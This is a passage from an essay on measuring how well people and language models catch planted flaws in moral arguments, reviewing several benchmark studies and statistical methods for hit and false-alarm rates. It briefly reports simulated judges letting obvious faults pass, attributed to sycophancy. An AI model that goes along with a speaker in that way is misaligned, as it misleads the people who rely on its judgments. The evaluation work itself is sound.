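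The errors in both studies' tasks are clearer than those in moral arguments. But the studies raise a practical problem for any test of human graders, because a teacher who takes the booklet home can now ask a language model for its opinion of every text. Nahar and colleagues relied on their recruitment platform's checks to reject answers that looked machine-written, but these can't detect someone who reads a model's critique and then ticks a box. If the test is meant to measure what graders notice unaided, they have to take it under supervision. If they will have a model's help in their ordinary work, the tester can give half of them the same model during the test and compare the two halves' hit rates and false-alarm rates.

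## What tests of automated graders have found

To find flaws in a text, an automated grader has to think of objections and then judge whether they are any good. The published test closest to moral argument measures the second skill. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of 442 texts that argue for positions on subjects such as normative ethics, politics, philosophy of mind and the risks of AI. Most of the texts come from books, blogs, magazines and coursework, so their flaws are mostly natural rather than planted. Language models wrote about half the critiques.

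Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how much the position depends on the point under attack (centrality), how well the attack succeeds (strength), how much of the critique is true (correctness) and its overall quality. The scales are separate because an objection can be true and still do little damage. For example, utilitarianism, the theory that people ought to produce as much well-being as possible, runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite. This objection is hard to deny, but it barely affects an argument that limits the theory to finite cases.

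### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One of the texts claims to derive an "ought" from two statements of fact.

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, line 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Line 1 only states what somebody believes, so a person who thinks nobody ought to marry anybody can accept it. According to another critique, the "ought" is in line 2, because all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs can be true only if people really ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

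The language model Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. It wrote that line 1 is grammatically a description but "smuggles in normative content", and it called the objection "devastating". Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset and consider it fairly typical, since the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models a few rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

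Suppose a tester used this argument in a planted-flaw test and the answer key put the fault in line 2. A grader who objected to line 1 would have missed the planted flaw, but Opus 4 would have accepted the objection if it had marked the reports without the key.

### Ranking objections to philosophical arguments

Cooper and colleagues compare models by taking every pair of critiques of the same text and checking whether the model ranks them in the same order as Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset. The penalty is zero for a correct order, the difference between her two ratings for a wrong order, and half that difference for a tie. She gave ratings of 0 and 1 to the two critiques above, so a model that preferred the wrong one would get a penalty of 1, while swapping two critiques that she rated 0.45 and 0.43 would add only 0.02. The average penalties below cover 856 pairs of critiques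 on 255 texts, and each is uncertain by about 0.02 either way.

| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.131 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

Random guessing gets about half the pairs wrong, so a judge that got every pair backwards would lose about 0.35. GPT-5's error is somewhat less than half that of random guessing. Two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, do no better than guessing. MoReBench's judge, gpt-oss-120b, is closer to guessing than to GPT-5, but Cooper and colleagues ran a compressed copy, and MoReBench gives the model a different task.

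Cooper and colleagues also compared ten models with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Six did better with it, three did worse and one did the same, but even the largest differences, about 0.015, are within the margin of error. The researchers guess that companies train this mode mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to questions like these.

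The ranking does not show how poor the models' absolute scores are. Measured by average squared difference from the expert's overall rating, only a few of the best models beat a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average score of just over 0.3. A teacher can therefore trust a model more to decide which of two essays argues better than to decide whether an essay deserves a pass.

Style may have raised the models' scores. The long critiques that the team wrote are nearly always strong, and those written by models are disproportionately weak. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could do well in "meaningless ways" by picking up on such differences. But they also deliberately added critiques on which the best automated judges disagreed, which makes the test harder for the models that the table ranks highest. Matched pairs would remove the problem with style.

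### How far the experts agree

The planted-flaw method assumes that people who disagree about the verdict can still agree on whether a step fails. Cooper and colleagues offer some direct evidence for this. Four of them independently rated 52 critiques of 19 texts, and two others rated some of these. The raters then discussed their differences in seven or eight hours of meetings, with instructions to change a rating only for a reason about the argument, never merely because others disagreed. Almost all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In at least one case, raters took opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct but largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

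Most of the large initial disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different standards for how much detail an objection needs. Three remained after discussion. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. In another, they disagreed about how compelling an imagined example was, and in the third, about whether the author had already allowed for the objection.

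The team also describes a moral case in which raters could not always agree on how to rate a critique. The original text argues that choosing a deaf embryo in fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique replies that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person, and the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find such "person-affecting" views appealing, but philosophers know serious arguments against them. The raters disagreed about whether to rate the critique by its first impression or in light of those arguments. A test does not need to resolve this disagreement if its answer key avoids disputed moral premises.

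The human raters agreed with one another more closely than GPT-5 agreed with any rater Cooper and colleagues report on. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, on a measure that combines the differences on all the scales, while GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208. The gap was similar for two other experts, with 127 and 103 critiques. The raters are colleagues who share many interests, so strangers might agree less.

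### Newer models

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-5's successors and rivals. The dataset, now called LMCA, has grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 texts. The team has also changed the scoring, so the new scores can't be compared with the ranking errors above. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

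Claude Opus 5 had the best result in August 2026, scoring 73.6 on an index that combines LMCA (60%), a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent (20%), and a set of questions on decision theory (20%). The decision theory questions have become easy, and another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, gets 98% of them right. If Opus 5 does about as well, its weighted average on the other two parts is roughly 68. A perfect judge would average about 89, because the experts' ratings are noisy and Cooper and colleagues estimate that the most a model can expect on LMCA is about 85.

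They report that scores on the index have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, and they loosely estimate that models will start to reach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. So automated graders are getting better at telling good objections from bad ones, but were still some way behind the experts this summer. These results don't show whether a model that reads a flawed argument will think of the right objection by itself.

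### Errors planted in research papers

FLAWS, the collection of research papers with inserted errors, tests only whether a model can find the error. Xi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 identify a paper's main claims and undermine one by rewriting one or more passages. This produced 713 altered copies, each with one planted error. Some papers appear twice, altered once by each model. Five models, told to look for errors, then read the papers and listed up to ten suspicious excerpts, with the most serious first. A model scored a hit if any excerpt matched the planted error.

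| Model | First excerpt | First three | Up to ten | Average number listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

With ten excerpts allowed, GPT-5 finds about twice as many planted errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also lists more than twice as many excerpts. When only the first three excerpts count, its lead shrinks to 19.2% against 15.7%. Each of the five models found about one planted error for every 19 to 25 excerpts it listed, so much of the ranking in the "up to ten" column comes from how many excerpts each model listed.

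Xi and colleagues did not report a run on the unaltered papers, so the study has no false-alarm rate and does not show how many of the other excerpts were groundless.

The 39.1% is also lower than it would be for errors in general, because the team kept only errors that a strong model had missed, which is the selection problem described earlier. They first had the model that planted each error judge whether it was too easy. Then they gave the altered paper to a fresh session of the same model, told it that somebody had broken one of the paper's claims, and discarded every error it found. GPT-5 found 726 of its own 1,358 remaining errors (53%) in this second step, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 47% of its own.

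In the main test, GPT-5 located 31% of the errors that it had planted itself and had failed to find during filtering. It was now reading a finished PDF instead of the source file, and the marking was more lenient, but a good part of the change may be chance. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the filter would have removed a few more errors, and that they ran it only once because of the cost.

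To keep this from distorting the ranking, they left out each model's results on its own errors and adjusted for GPT-5's errors being harder for all the models. GPT-5 still came first, though the interval for its score overlaps with DeepSeek's. The automatic marking seems reliable. It matched the human judgment in 246 of the 253 cases where two people agreed on whether a model had found the error.

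All of this evidence comes from outside moral argument. A research paper is many times longer than a moral justification, and its errors concern methods and results on which specialists mostly agree. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia and colleagues, 2025), a collection of annotated errors. They group it with work on subjects that have undisputed right answers, such as computer programming.

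### Flawed answers in a simulated court

Models did far better when the flaw was in a single spoken answer. In the moot-court study by Zhang and colleagues, language models played US Supreme Court justices in hearings from the first half of 2024. For seven of the ten kinds of planted flaw, the best simulated justices challenged the flaw in over 80% of cases.

All of the graders struggled with the two kinds of flaw that Zhang and colleagues call "numbers" and "sampling". If that weakness carries over to ethics, an argument like the one about Northfield and Southfield, where the count of complications obscures the rate, may be harder for automated graders than its writer expects.

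The wording of the instructions mattered here too. The models caught more planted flaws when the prompt described them as judges in a moot court competition and told them to call out even minor logical flaws than they did with the other prompts. The study includes no answers without a planted flaw for comparison, so it can't show whether this prompt made the models more perceptive or only more quarrelsome. There is some reason to suspect they were only more quarrelsome, because the simulated justices were more combative than the real ones overall, and this prompt made every model more combative still. But a hostile question counted as a catch only if it challenged the planted flaw.

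Zhang and colleagues also let some of the models look things up. Searching the documents filed in the case helped two of them catch false statements about the law. Adding a search of the open web did not reliably help with any kind of flaw, including false statements of fact. Someone testing whether an automated grader can catch a claim like the one about dialysis should run the test with and without web access, rather than assume that access will be enough.

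As a simulated justice working from a prompt alone, gpt-oss-120b ranked first of eight simulators at raising the legal issues that came up in the real hearings, and sixth at catching planted flaws. With search tools, it ranked sixth and seventh, respectively. These results bear on MoReBench because its judge mostly checks whether a response mentions the right considerations, which is more like raising the right issues than catching flaws. The comparison between the two skills is imperfect, because the model also often confused which side the lawyer was on, and that would harm its objections more than its choice of topic.

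The models did worst in a separate set of hearings where the lawyer gave up her own case and argued for the other side. A human judge would hardly fail to notice this, but the simulators pushed back less than 10% of the time. They pushed back just as rarely when a lawyer brought in political talking points that the justice was known to oppose, and less than 40% of the time when a lawyer was rude. Zhang and colleagues blame sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with whoever is talking to them. The lawyers' answers aren't flawed arguments in the sense used here, but the results suggest that a model that knows how to find a fault can still let an obvious one pass when its instructions don't direct it to look.

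### Noticing a fallacy without being asked

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, measured this difference directly. They built 1,260 short scenes in Chinese, each with a dialogue in which one person uses a fallacy to try to get another to do something. The six kinds of fallacy include straw men, false dilemmas and appeals to emotion. In an invented example, a colleague says, "If you cared about this team at all, you'd sign the safety report tonight." They varied the characters' relationship and personality to turn the scenes into about 50,000 scenarios, which provide much less independent evidence than 50,000 separate scenes would.

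Five models took two tests based on the scenes. In one, they had to say whether the text contained a fallacy. In the other, they played the person being addressed and replied in character, with no hint that anything was wrong. Because a polite reply can hide suspicion, an interviewer playing a close friend then asked whether the model would do what the other person wanted, and why. A model counted as aware if it pointed out that there was a fallacy, named the kind or explained the faulty reasoning.

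| Model | Fallacies detected when asked | Aware in the first reply | Aware after the friend's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 12% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 94% | 19% | 27% |
| GLM-4 | 59% | 14% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 36% | 53% |

The average drops from 81% to 34%. Niu and colleagues report a higher average for the first task, 88.5, but that is an F1 score. Each model's F1 score is exactly what it would be if every test item contained a fallacy and the model detected the share in the table. The first column therefore does not measure false alarms, which may well have been common. In the SmartyPat study, models that caught nearly every fallacy also flagged many sound sentences.

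The gap between the columns overstates how often the models missed the fallacy. Someone playing a worried colleague can recognise emotional blackmail and still answer "I understand, but I can't sign tonight", and that reply, like a similar answer to the friend, might not count as awareness. Niu and colleagues found cases in which a model refused to do what the fallacy was meant to bring about without recognising the fallacy. A grader does the equivalent when it gives a low score with the wrong reason or none.

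The design is also partly circular, because GPT-4 Turbo drafted the scenes, took the test and decided whether each model's replies showed awareness. Three annotators corrected the drafts, and in 1,200 sampled cases GPT-4 Turbo's decisions agreed well with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83). GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at detecting fallacies when asked, perhaps partly because it had drafted the scenes, but it came fourth of five at noticing them unasked.

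The models noticed fallacies most often in scenes of conflict and competition, and least often where the characters were cooperating or accommodating each other. Straw men and red herrings (irrelevant distractions) were among the easiest fallacies to notice, and appeals to emotion were the hardest. Moral justifications often appeal to sympathy and are seldom combative. If automated graders react as these models did, testing them on an even mix of warm and combative texts would guard against mistaking a reaction to tone for skill at finding flaws.

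DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, detected the most flaws. Niu and colleagues compared it with the model DeepSeek built it from and credited its reasoning training rather than its size. Cooper and colleagues, however, found that thinking made little difference. The tasks may explain the discrepancy. A judge of critiques is given the objection, whereas a model without that help must find one itself, and extra reasoning gives it more chances to do so. Still, a comparison of one pair of models is limited evidence.

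Peer review offers a little supporting evidence. Liu and Shah (2023), cited by Xi and colleagues, put one error into each of 13 short papers. Models such as GPT-4 did poorly when asked to review a whole paper and better when asked specifically for errors. Grading a moral justification for quality falls between these conditions, because the grader is asked to be critical but not to look for a broken step.

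### The results side by side

The table also includes the two studies from earlier sections that have usable figures for false alarms, by Park and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. Developers have since replaced the best model in every row, though Opus 5 only last month. Current models probably detect more flaws than the older rates suggest. On Cooper and colleagues' ranking test, OpenAI's models improved from 0.152 for an early 2024 version of GPT-4 to 0.080 for GPT-5. No comparable figures over time are available for false alarms.

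| Study | Task | Flaws | Told to look for flaws? | Detection | False alarms | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, 2025 | Rate objections to philosophical arguments | Mostly natural | Given the objection | Ranking error 0.080 (random 0.173) | No rate reported | GPT-5 (superseded) |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2026 | The same, plus consistency and decision theory | Mostly natural | Given the objection | Index score 73.6 (ceiling about 91) | No rate reported | Claude Opus 5 (superseded) |
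| Xi and colleagues | Find the error in a research paper | Planted, easy ones removed | Yes | 39.1% with ten excerpts | Not measured | GPT-5 (superseded) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Question a lawyer | Planted, ten kinds | With one of the prompts | Over 80% for seven kinds | Not measured | Gemini 2.5 Pro (superseded) |
| Niu and colleagues, asked | Say whether a dialogue contains a fallacy | Planted, six kinds | Yes | 59% to 94% | Not measured | GPT-4 Turbo (superseded) |
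| Niu and colleagues, unasked | Reply in character | Planted, six kinds | No | 21% to 53% | Not measured | DeepSeek-R1 (superseded) |
| Park and colleagues | Check an explanation of a moral verdict | Planted omissions | Yes, with a list of errors | 79% | 20% | Average of several 2025 models (superseded) |
| Xu and colleagues | Pick out illogical sentences | Natural and generated | Yes | Nearly all | Roughly 14% to 37% on the natural ones | Nine models from 2025 or earlier (superseded) |

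## What a detection rate shows about a grader

Suppose a teacher uses a language model to score her students' essays on moral questions. A tester gives the model 60 arguments, each with a step deliberately removed, and it reports the flaw in 18 of them. The teacher would need a further argument to decide from this result whether to distrust the model's marks.

1. The grader missed most of the planted missing links.
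2. Planted missing links resemble the ones in students' essays.
3. The test resembled the grading of essays.
4. Therefore the grader's scores overlook most of the missing links in students' essays.

The premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and each of them can be false.

The grader missed most of the flaws. It reported 18 of 60, so its true hit rate is probably between 20% and 43%. But a grader may detect a flaw without reporting it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that reviews scientific papers and keeps a log as it reads. On 115 papers with one planted error each, its final reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, and its log contained some of the others. If a grader detects a flaw but ignores it when scoring, that doesn't help a teacher who sees only the score.

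The test also differs from ordinary essay grading because it asks whether there is an error, half the texts contain one, and no student is waiting for a mark. Being asked about errors should help the grader, so a grader that misses a flaw despite this hint will probably miss it without one. But a person may read a real essay more carefully than a test booklet, so the test may understate how many flaws they would catch in ordinary grading. To avoid both problems, the tester can get a teacher's agreement in advance and then slip a few flawed arguments into her usual pile of essays, without telling her which week. Another teacher grades the same arguments without the flaws, and the tester compares the scores.

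### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers have sometimes tested the same detector on planted and natural errors, and the planted errors have usually been easier to find. None of this research concerns moral arguments.

The most extreme case comes from *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010). In an earlier study, programs that check spreadsheets had flagged between 27% and 84% of 17 planted errors. Aurigemma and Panko tested two programs on 97 errors that business students had made by accident. Five people who knew the errors' locations judged whether each program had usefully flagged each error, and only 5 of their 970 judgments, about 0.5%, were positive. Other students, who didn't know where the errors were, found 56% of them, roughly the share of planted errors that people find.

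The programs look for signs of a slip, such as a formula that doesn't match its neighbours. But 84% of the natural errors arose because the student had planned the wrong calculation, which leaves no such sign if it is entered without a slip. Aurigemma and Panko didn't use the programs' other features, such as maps of a spreadsheet's structure. In a different study of 50 working business spreadsheets, automated tools accounted for about four in five of the errors that anyone found, though that count leaves out the errors that nobody found.

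*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) describes a model trained on planted bugs in computer code. The model was nearly perfect on a test set made the same way, but the share of bugs it caught fell by 56% when real bugs replaced the planted ones in the test.

Language models that review papers show a similar gap. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted contradictions in papers on AI, and their best system caught over 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims. It found the error in 26% of papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a real error, or 16% if the review had to match those authors' explanation exactly. But the withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, and the review systems were built for machine learning conferences, so the change of subject may explain much of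 the drop.

In computer code, by contrast, McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were harder for people to spot than natural ones, and more serious on average. But their natural bugs were ones that a person had already caught, which makes natural bugs look easier to spot than they are. The contractors who planted the other bugs had also tried to choose ones that a model would sometimes miss.

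McAleese and colleagues also trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, to check whether the planting was recognisable. Small models struggled, but larger ones did better. A tester can do something similar with moral arguments by asking a model or a colleague to sort planted flaws from natural ones of the same kind. If the sorting succeeds, something other than the broken step distinguishes the planted flaws.

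### Why failing is stronger evidence than passing

If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, a grader that misses them will probably miss natural ones too, but a grader that catches them may still miss natural ones. Suppose that half of all graders are good at noticing missing links in ordinary essays and half are bad at it, and that the good graders pass the planted-flaw test 95% of the time and the bad ones 40% of the time. A grader that fails the test then has about a 92% chance of being bad, while a grader that passes has about a 70% chance of being good.

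- Among graders that pass, 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40), or 70%, are good.
- Among graders that fail, 0.60 ÷ (0.05 + 0.60), or 92%, are bad.

A pass therefore raises the chance that a grader is good from 50% to 70%, but a fail raises the chance that it is bad from 50% to 92%. Teo and colleagues reason the same way about their contradictions, which sometimes read awkwardly. This should make them easier to find, so the low scores of most systems are more worrying.

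This reasoning depends on the planted flaws being easy. If the tester has kept only flaws that a strong model missed, good graders might pass 40% of the time and bad ones 5%. Then, if half the graders are good, 89% of those that pass are good but only 61% of those that fail are bad, so passing is stronger evidence than failing. A tester who has deliberately made the flaws difficult therefore shouldn't conclude that a grader is useless because it failed to find them.

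A pass is also evidence only about the kinds of flaw in the set. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the eleven systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors planted in psychology papers. All seven missed errors were omissions, where the tester had deleted something the paper needed. For example, one paper no longer stated that it had reported every measure, and no system flagged the missing statement. If the set had contained no omissions, the systems would have had a perfect joint score, and the test would not have revealed this weakness.

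### When one argument in twenty is flawed

Half the arguments in the test contain a planted flaw. The share may be far lower in real use, which would make a flagged argument less likely to be flawed. Graders A and B from the earlier example have hit rates of 75% and 55% and false-alarm rates of 30% and 5%. If 5% of real arguments are flawed, 2,000 arguments would include 100 flawed and 1,900 clean ones.

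| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments flagged | 75 | 55 |
| Clean arguments flagged | 570 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 37% |
| Share of passed arguments that are flawed | 1.8% | 2.4% |

In the test itself, 71% of A's flags and 92% of B's were right. Neither grader has got worse, but there are now 19 clean arguments for every flawed one. If p is the share of arguments that are flawed, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is:

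p × H ÷ [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

For half of A's flags to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to about 4%.

He et al. saw this happen with a bug detector. After swapping real bugs into their test, they added a large amount of correct code to match the proportion of bugs in real code, and only 3% of the detector's reports were right.

The calculation assumes that the rates from the test still hold when flaws are rare, which may be false for people. It also counts every flag on an argument without a recorded flaw as wrong, which can be unfair to the grader. For example, *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of real software bugs, lists 2,457 bugs but estimates, from the rate at which programmers were fixing them, that people would eventually fix between 5,200 and 9,400. Against that list, only 26% to 47% of a perfect bug finder's reports would count as correct. Real moral arguments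 also contain flaws that nobody has recorded, so the tester should have people check a sample of the flags before calling them false.

The 5% is invented, but a grader's flags can be used to estimate the real share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction, which in the terms used here is:

estimated share flawed = (share flagged − F) ÷ (H − F)

Grader A flags 645 of the 2,000 arguments, or 32.25%, so the estimate is (32.25 − 30) ÷ (75 − 30), which is 5%. This estimate is very sensitive to A's false-alarm rate. If that rate were 28% instead of 30%, the estimate would be 9%, and if it were 33%, the estimate would be negative. A's test used 40 clean versions, so its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when H − F is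 small, as it is for any grader that can hardly tell flawed texts from clean ones.

A grader that flags almost nothing gives no estimate of the number of flaws. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that checked conversations with automated sales agents recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one batch it reported no failures. No formula can recover the true number of failures from a count of zero. A school therefore can't conclude that its students' reasoning is good just because its automated grader flags no flaws.

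### Mills's estimate

The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed in 1972 that testers could use planted errors to estimate how many natural ones a program contains. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, explains the method. One member of a team plants S errors, and the others search the program. If they find s of the planted errors and n natural ones, the estimated number of natural errors is:

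N = S × n ÷ s

The same method works for a pile of essays. Suppose a tester hides 20 flaws in the pile, and a grader finds 8 of them along with 6 natural flaws. The grader found 40% of the planted flaws. If it also found 40% of the natural ones, the pile has about 15 natural flaws (6 ÷ 0.4), and the grader missed about 9. Someone has to check first that the 6 are real, since each false alarm adds 2.5 to the estimated total.

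Even if the planted and natural flaws are equally hard to find, the estimate is rough. Eight hits in 20 is compatible with a true hit rate of 22% to 61%, which puts the number of natural flaws between about 10 and 27. If the planted flaws are easier or harder to find than the natural ones, the estimate is biased, and a larger test won't fix that.

| How the natural flaws compare | Share of them the grader finds | True number, if it found 6 | Mills's estimate |
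|---|---|---|---|
| Harder than the planted flaws | 20% | 30 | 15 |
| Equally hard | 40% | 15 | 15 |
| Easier than the planted flaws | 60% | 10 | 15 |

If one of the spreadsheet programs flagged 80% of planted errors but only 5 of 970 natural ones, Mills's formula would give an estimate of about 6 natural errors instead of 970. Aurigemma and Panko cite work from 1998 that found a milder version of the problem, in which planting gave good estimates of easy-to-find errors but bad estimates of hard ones.

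*Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997) advises planting errors of every degree of severity across the whole program. That helps, but testers can't be sure the planted errors resemble the natural ones unless they already know what the natural ones are like, in which case they would have less need of the estimate.

### From medicine and news comments to moral arguments

Reviewers of medical papers found between a quarter and a third of the serious planted errors. Nobody has shown that detection rates carry over between subjects, so we can't conclude that teachers find about a third of the flaws in moral arguments.

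The best evidence about automated graders comes from astrophysics and machine learning. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 180 in 15 machine learning papers, and ran nearly all of the same twelve review systems on both sets. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Their own system, which uses several models and looks up cited papers, caught 71% and 77%. Its lead in astrophysics was statistically significant, but GPT-5.5's small lead in machine learning could be due to chance.

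Detection rates differed most between subjects for false claims about other papers. In astrophysics, the system that looked up the citations caught 47% of these claims, and no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning, it caught 53%, and three systems that weren't required to look anything up caught 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models knew the machine learning literature better. But a different model planted the errors in each subject, so some of the difference may come from how the errors were planted.

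If rates can shift this much between two technical subjects, results from medicine are a weak guide to ethics. I expect detection of false empirical premises to vary most by subject, because it depends on knowledge. The ability to spot an affirmed consequent seems more likely to carry over from an argument about drug trials to one about kidney sales, but that is a guess. The study of news comments is also a weak guide, because it avoided charged subjects.

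There is further reason for doubt when the grader is a language model. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of language models as judges, cites evidence that they often apply their own understanding of a criterion such as coherence instead of the definition in the prompt. A model that does this may apply different standards to a medical paper and a justification of euthanasia, even with the same prompt. The review also argues that a model's weakness at a task may limit its value as a judge of that task, so a model that reasons badly about ethics may be a poor grader of ethical reasoning.

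Testing whether results carry over requires giving the same graders the same kinds of flaw in several subjects, including ethics. If the graders that do best on medical arguments also do best on moral ones, at similar false-alarm rates, the subject that is cheaper to test in or better studied can stand in for the other when choosing between graders. The test needs many graders, because with only twelve, a correlation of 0.6 between their scores in the two subjects could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. Even a strong correlation would only help to rank graders, and wouldn't show that a grader with a 70% hit rate in medicine has the same rate in ethics.

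### Comparing people with models

An overall hit rate is a poor way to compare human and automated graders, because it hides differences in which errors each tends to find. In a study of planted spreadsheet errors that Aurigemma and Panko describe, 65 people caught 37% of the errors on average and 11 programs caught 27%. But the programs caught a number stored as text 82% of the time, compared with 15% for people. People caught a formula covering the wrong range 57% of the time, compared with 9% for the programs.

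The result also depends on who takes part. The contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The models still caught more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues put this down mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews and gaps in their knowledge, and they think other people could surely beat the models. Anyone comparing a language model with people should say whether the people were philosophers, teachers or volunteers paid by the hour.

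A difference between people and programs is more worrying for the inference from planted flaws to natural ones. The students in the spreadsheet study found natural errors at about the rate people usually find planted ones, but the programs' rate was much lower for natural errors than for planted ones. If language models are like those programs, a test with planted flaws will make them look better than they are in every comparison with people. But they may well be different, since they can follow what a text is about and the programs could not.

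A blind spot also affects more students when the grader is automated. A teacher who never notices equivocation marks only their own students' essays, but an automated grader with the same blind spot will give equivocating essays good marks in every school that uses it.

### Panels that miss the same flaws

Using several graders improves a poor hit rate only to the extent that they miss different flaws. If two graders each catch 60% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, together they will still catch only 60%.

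Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much combining the answers of nine language models from seven developers improves accuracy. The models had to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. On 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong together 51 times. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened less than once. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best single model beat the majority vote.

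Some of the items are ambiguous, so when nine models agree with each other against a narrow majority of people, the models may have a defensible reading. Planted flaws suit this measurement better because the answer key doesn't depend on a vote. Kohli's method requires only a record of which flaws each grader caught. Earlier, graders A and B read the same 40 flawed versions. Both graders caught 18 of the flaws, A alone caught 12, B alone caught 4, and neither caught 6. The correlation between their misses is called phi.

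φ = (18 × 6 − 12 × 4) ÷ √(30 × 10 × 22 × 18) = 0.17

The numbers under the root are the flaws that A caught and missed and the flaws that B caught and missed. Phi is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. For a panel of k graders with an average phi of φ̄ between pairs, the effective number of independent graders is:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄)

A and B are equivalent to 2 ÷ 1.17, or about 1.7, independent graders. Kohli's nine models had an average phi of 0.39 and were equivalent to 2.2. The same measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models were equivalent to about 3.5, and that choosing models from different families, or varying the prompt or the training seed, didn't remove the shared errors. A tester therefore can't assume that graders from different companies will miss different flaws.

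Detection rates are higher when a panel pools its objections than when it votes. With the psychology papers, the best system alone caught 71 of the planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing. But pooling also adds false alarms. Graders A and B together catch 34 of the 40 flaws (85%) and raise false alarms on 30% to 35% of the clean versions. According to signal detection theory, B could reach 89% at a false-alarm rate of 30% just by flagging more readily. Adding A would then waste money, even though the pair catches 12 more flaws than B does now. The best partner for a grader catches the flaws the first one misses and raises the same false alarms.

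Overlap between graders can also replace Mills's method for estimating the total number of flaws, without the need to plant any. In Pfleeger's example, one group finds 25 errors in a program and another finds 30, with 15 in common. The first group found half of the second group's errors, so it presumably found half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 50. The method assumes that the groups' misses are unrelated. Planted flaws can test that assumption, because their total is known. A caught 30 flaws and B caught 22, with 18 in common, which gives an estimate of 30 × 22 ÷ 18, or about 37, when there were 40. For graders with a higher phi, the estimate would fall much further short.

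### What a result can justify

A set of hit rates and false-alarm rates, one for each kind of flaw, supports several decisions.

Separate detection rates for each kind of flaw can show that a grader should be used for only some of them. If it catches 90% of false premises and 30% of equivocations, a school can act on its reports about facts, but a person has to check that an essay uses its words consistently, even when the grader flags nothing. The false-alarm rate matters too, and how much it matters depends on who deals with the false alarms. If a teacher rereads every flagged argument in the example of 2,000, grader A gives her 645 to read and grader B gives her 150. A's extra 495 contain 20 more flawed arguments, so she rereads about 25 arguments for each additional flawed one. This may be worthwhile for a hospital ethics committee and is probably too much for weekly homework.

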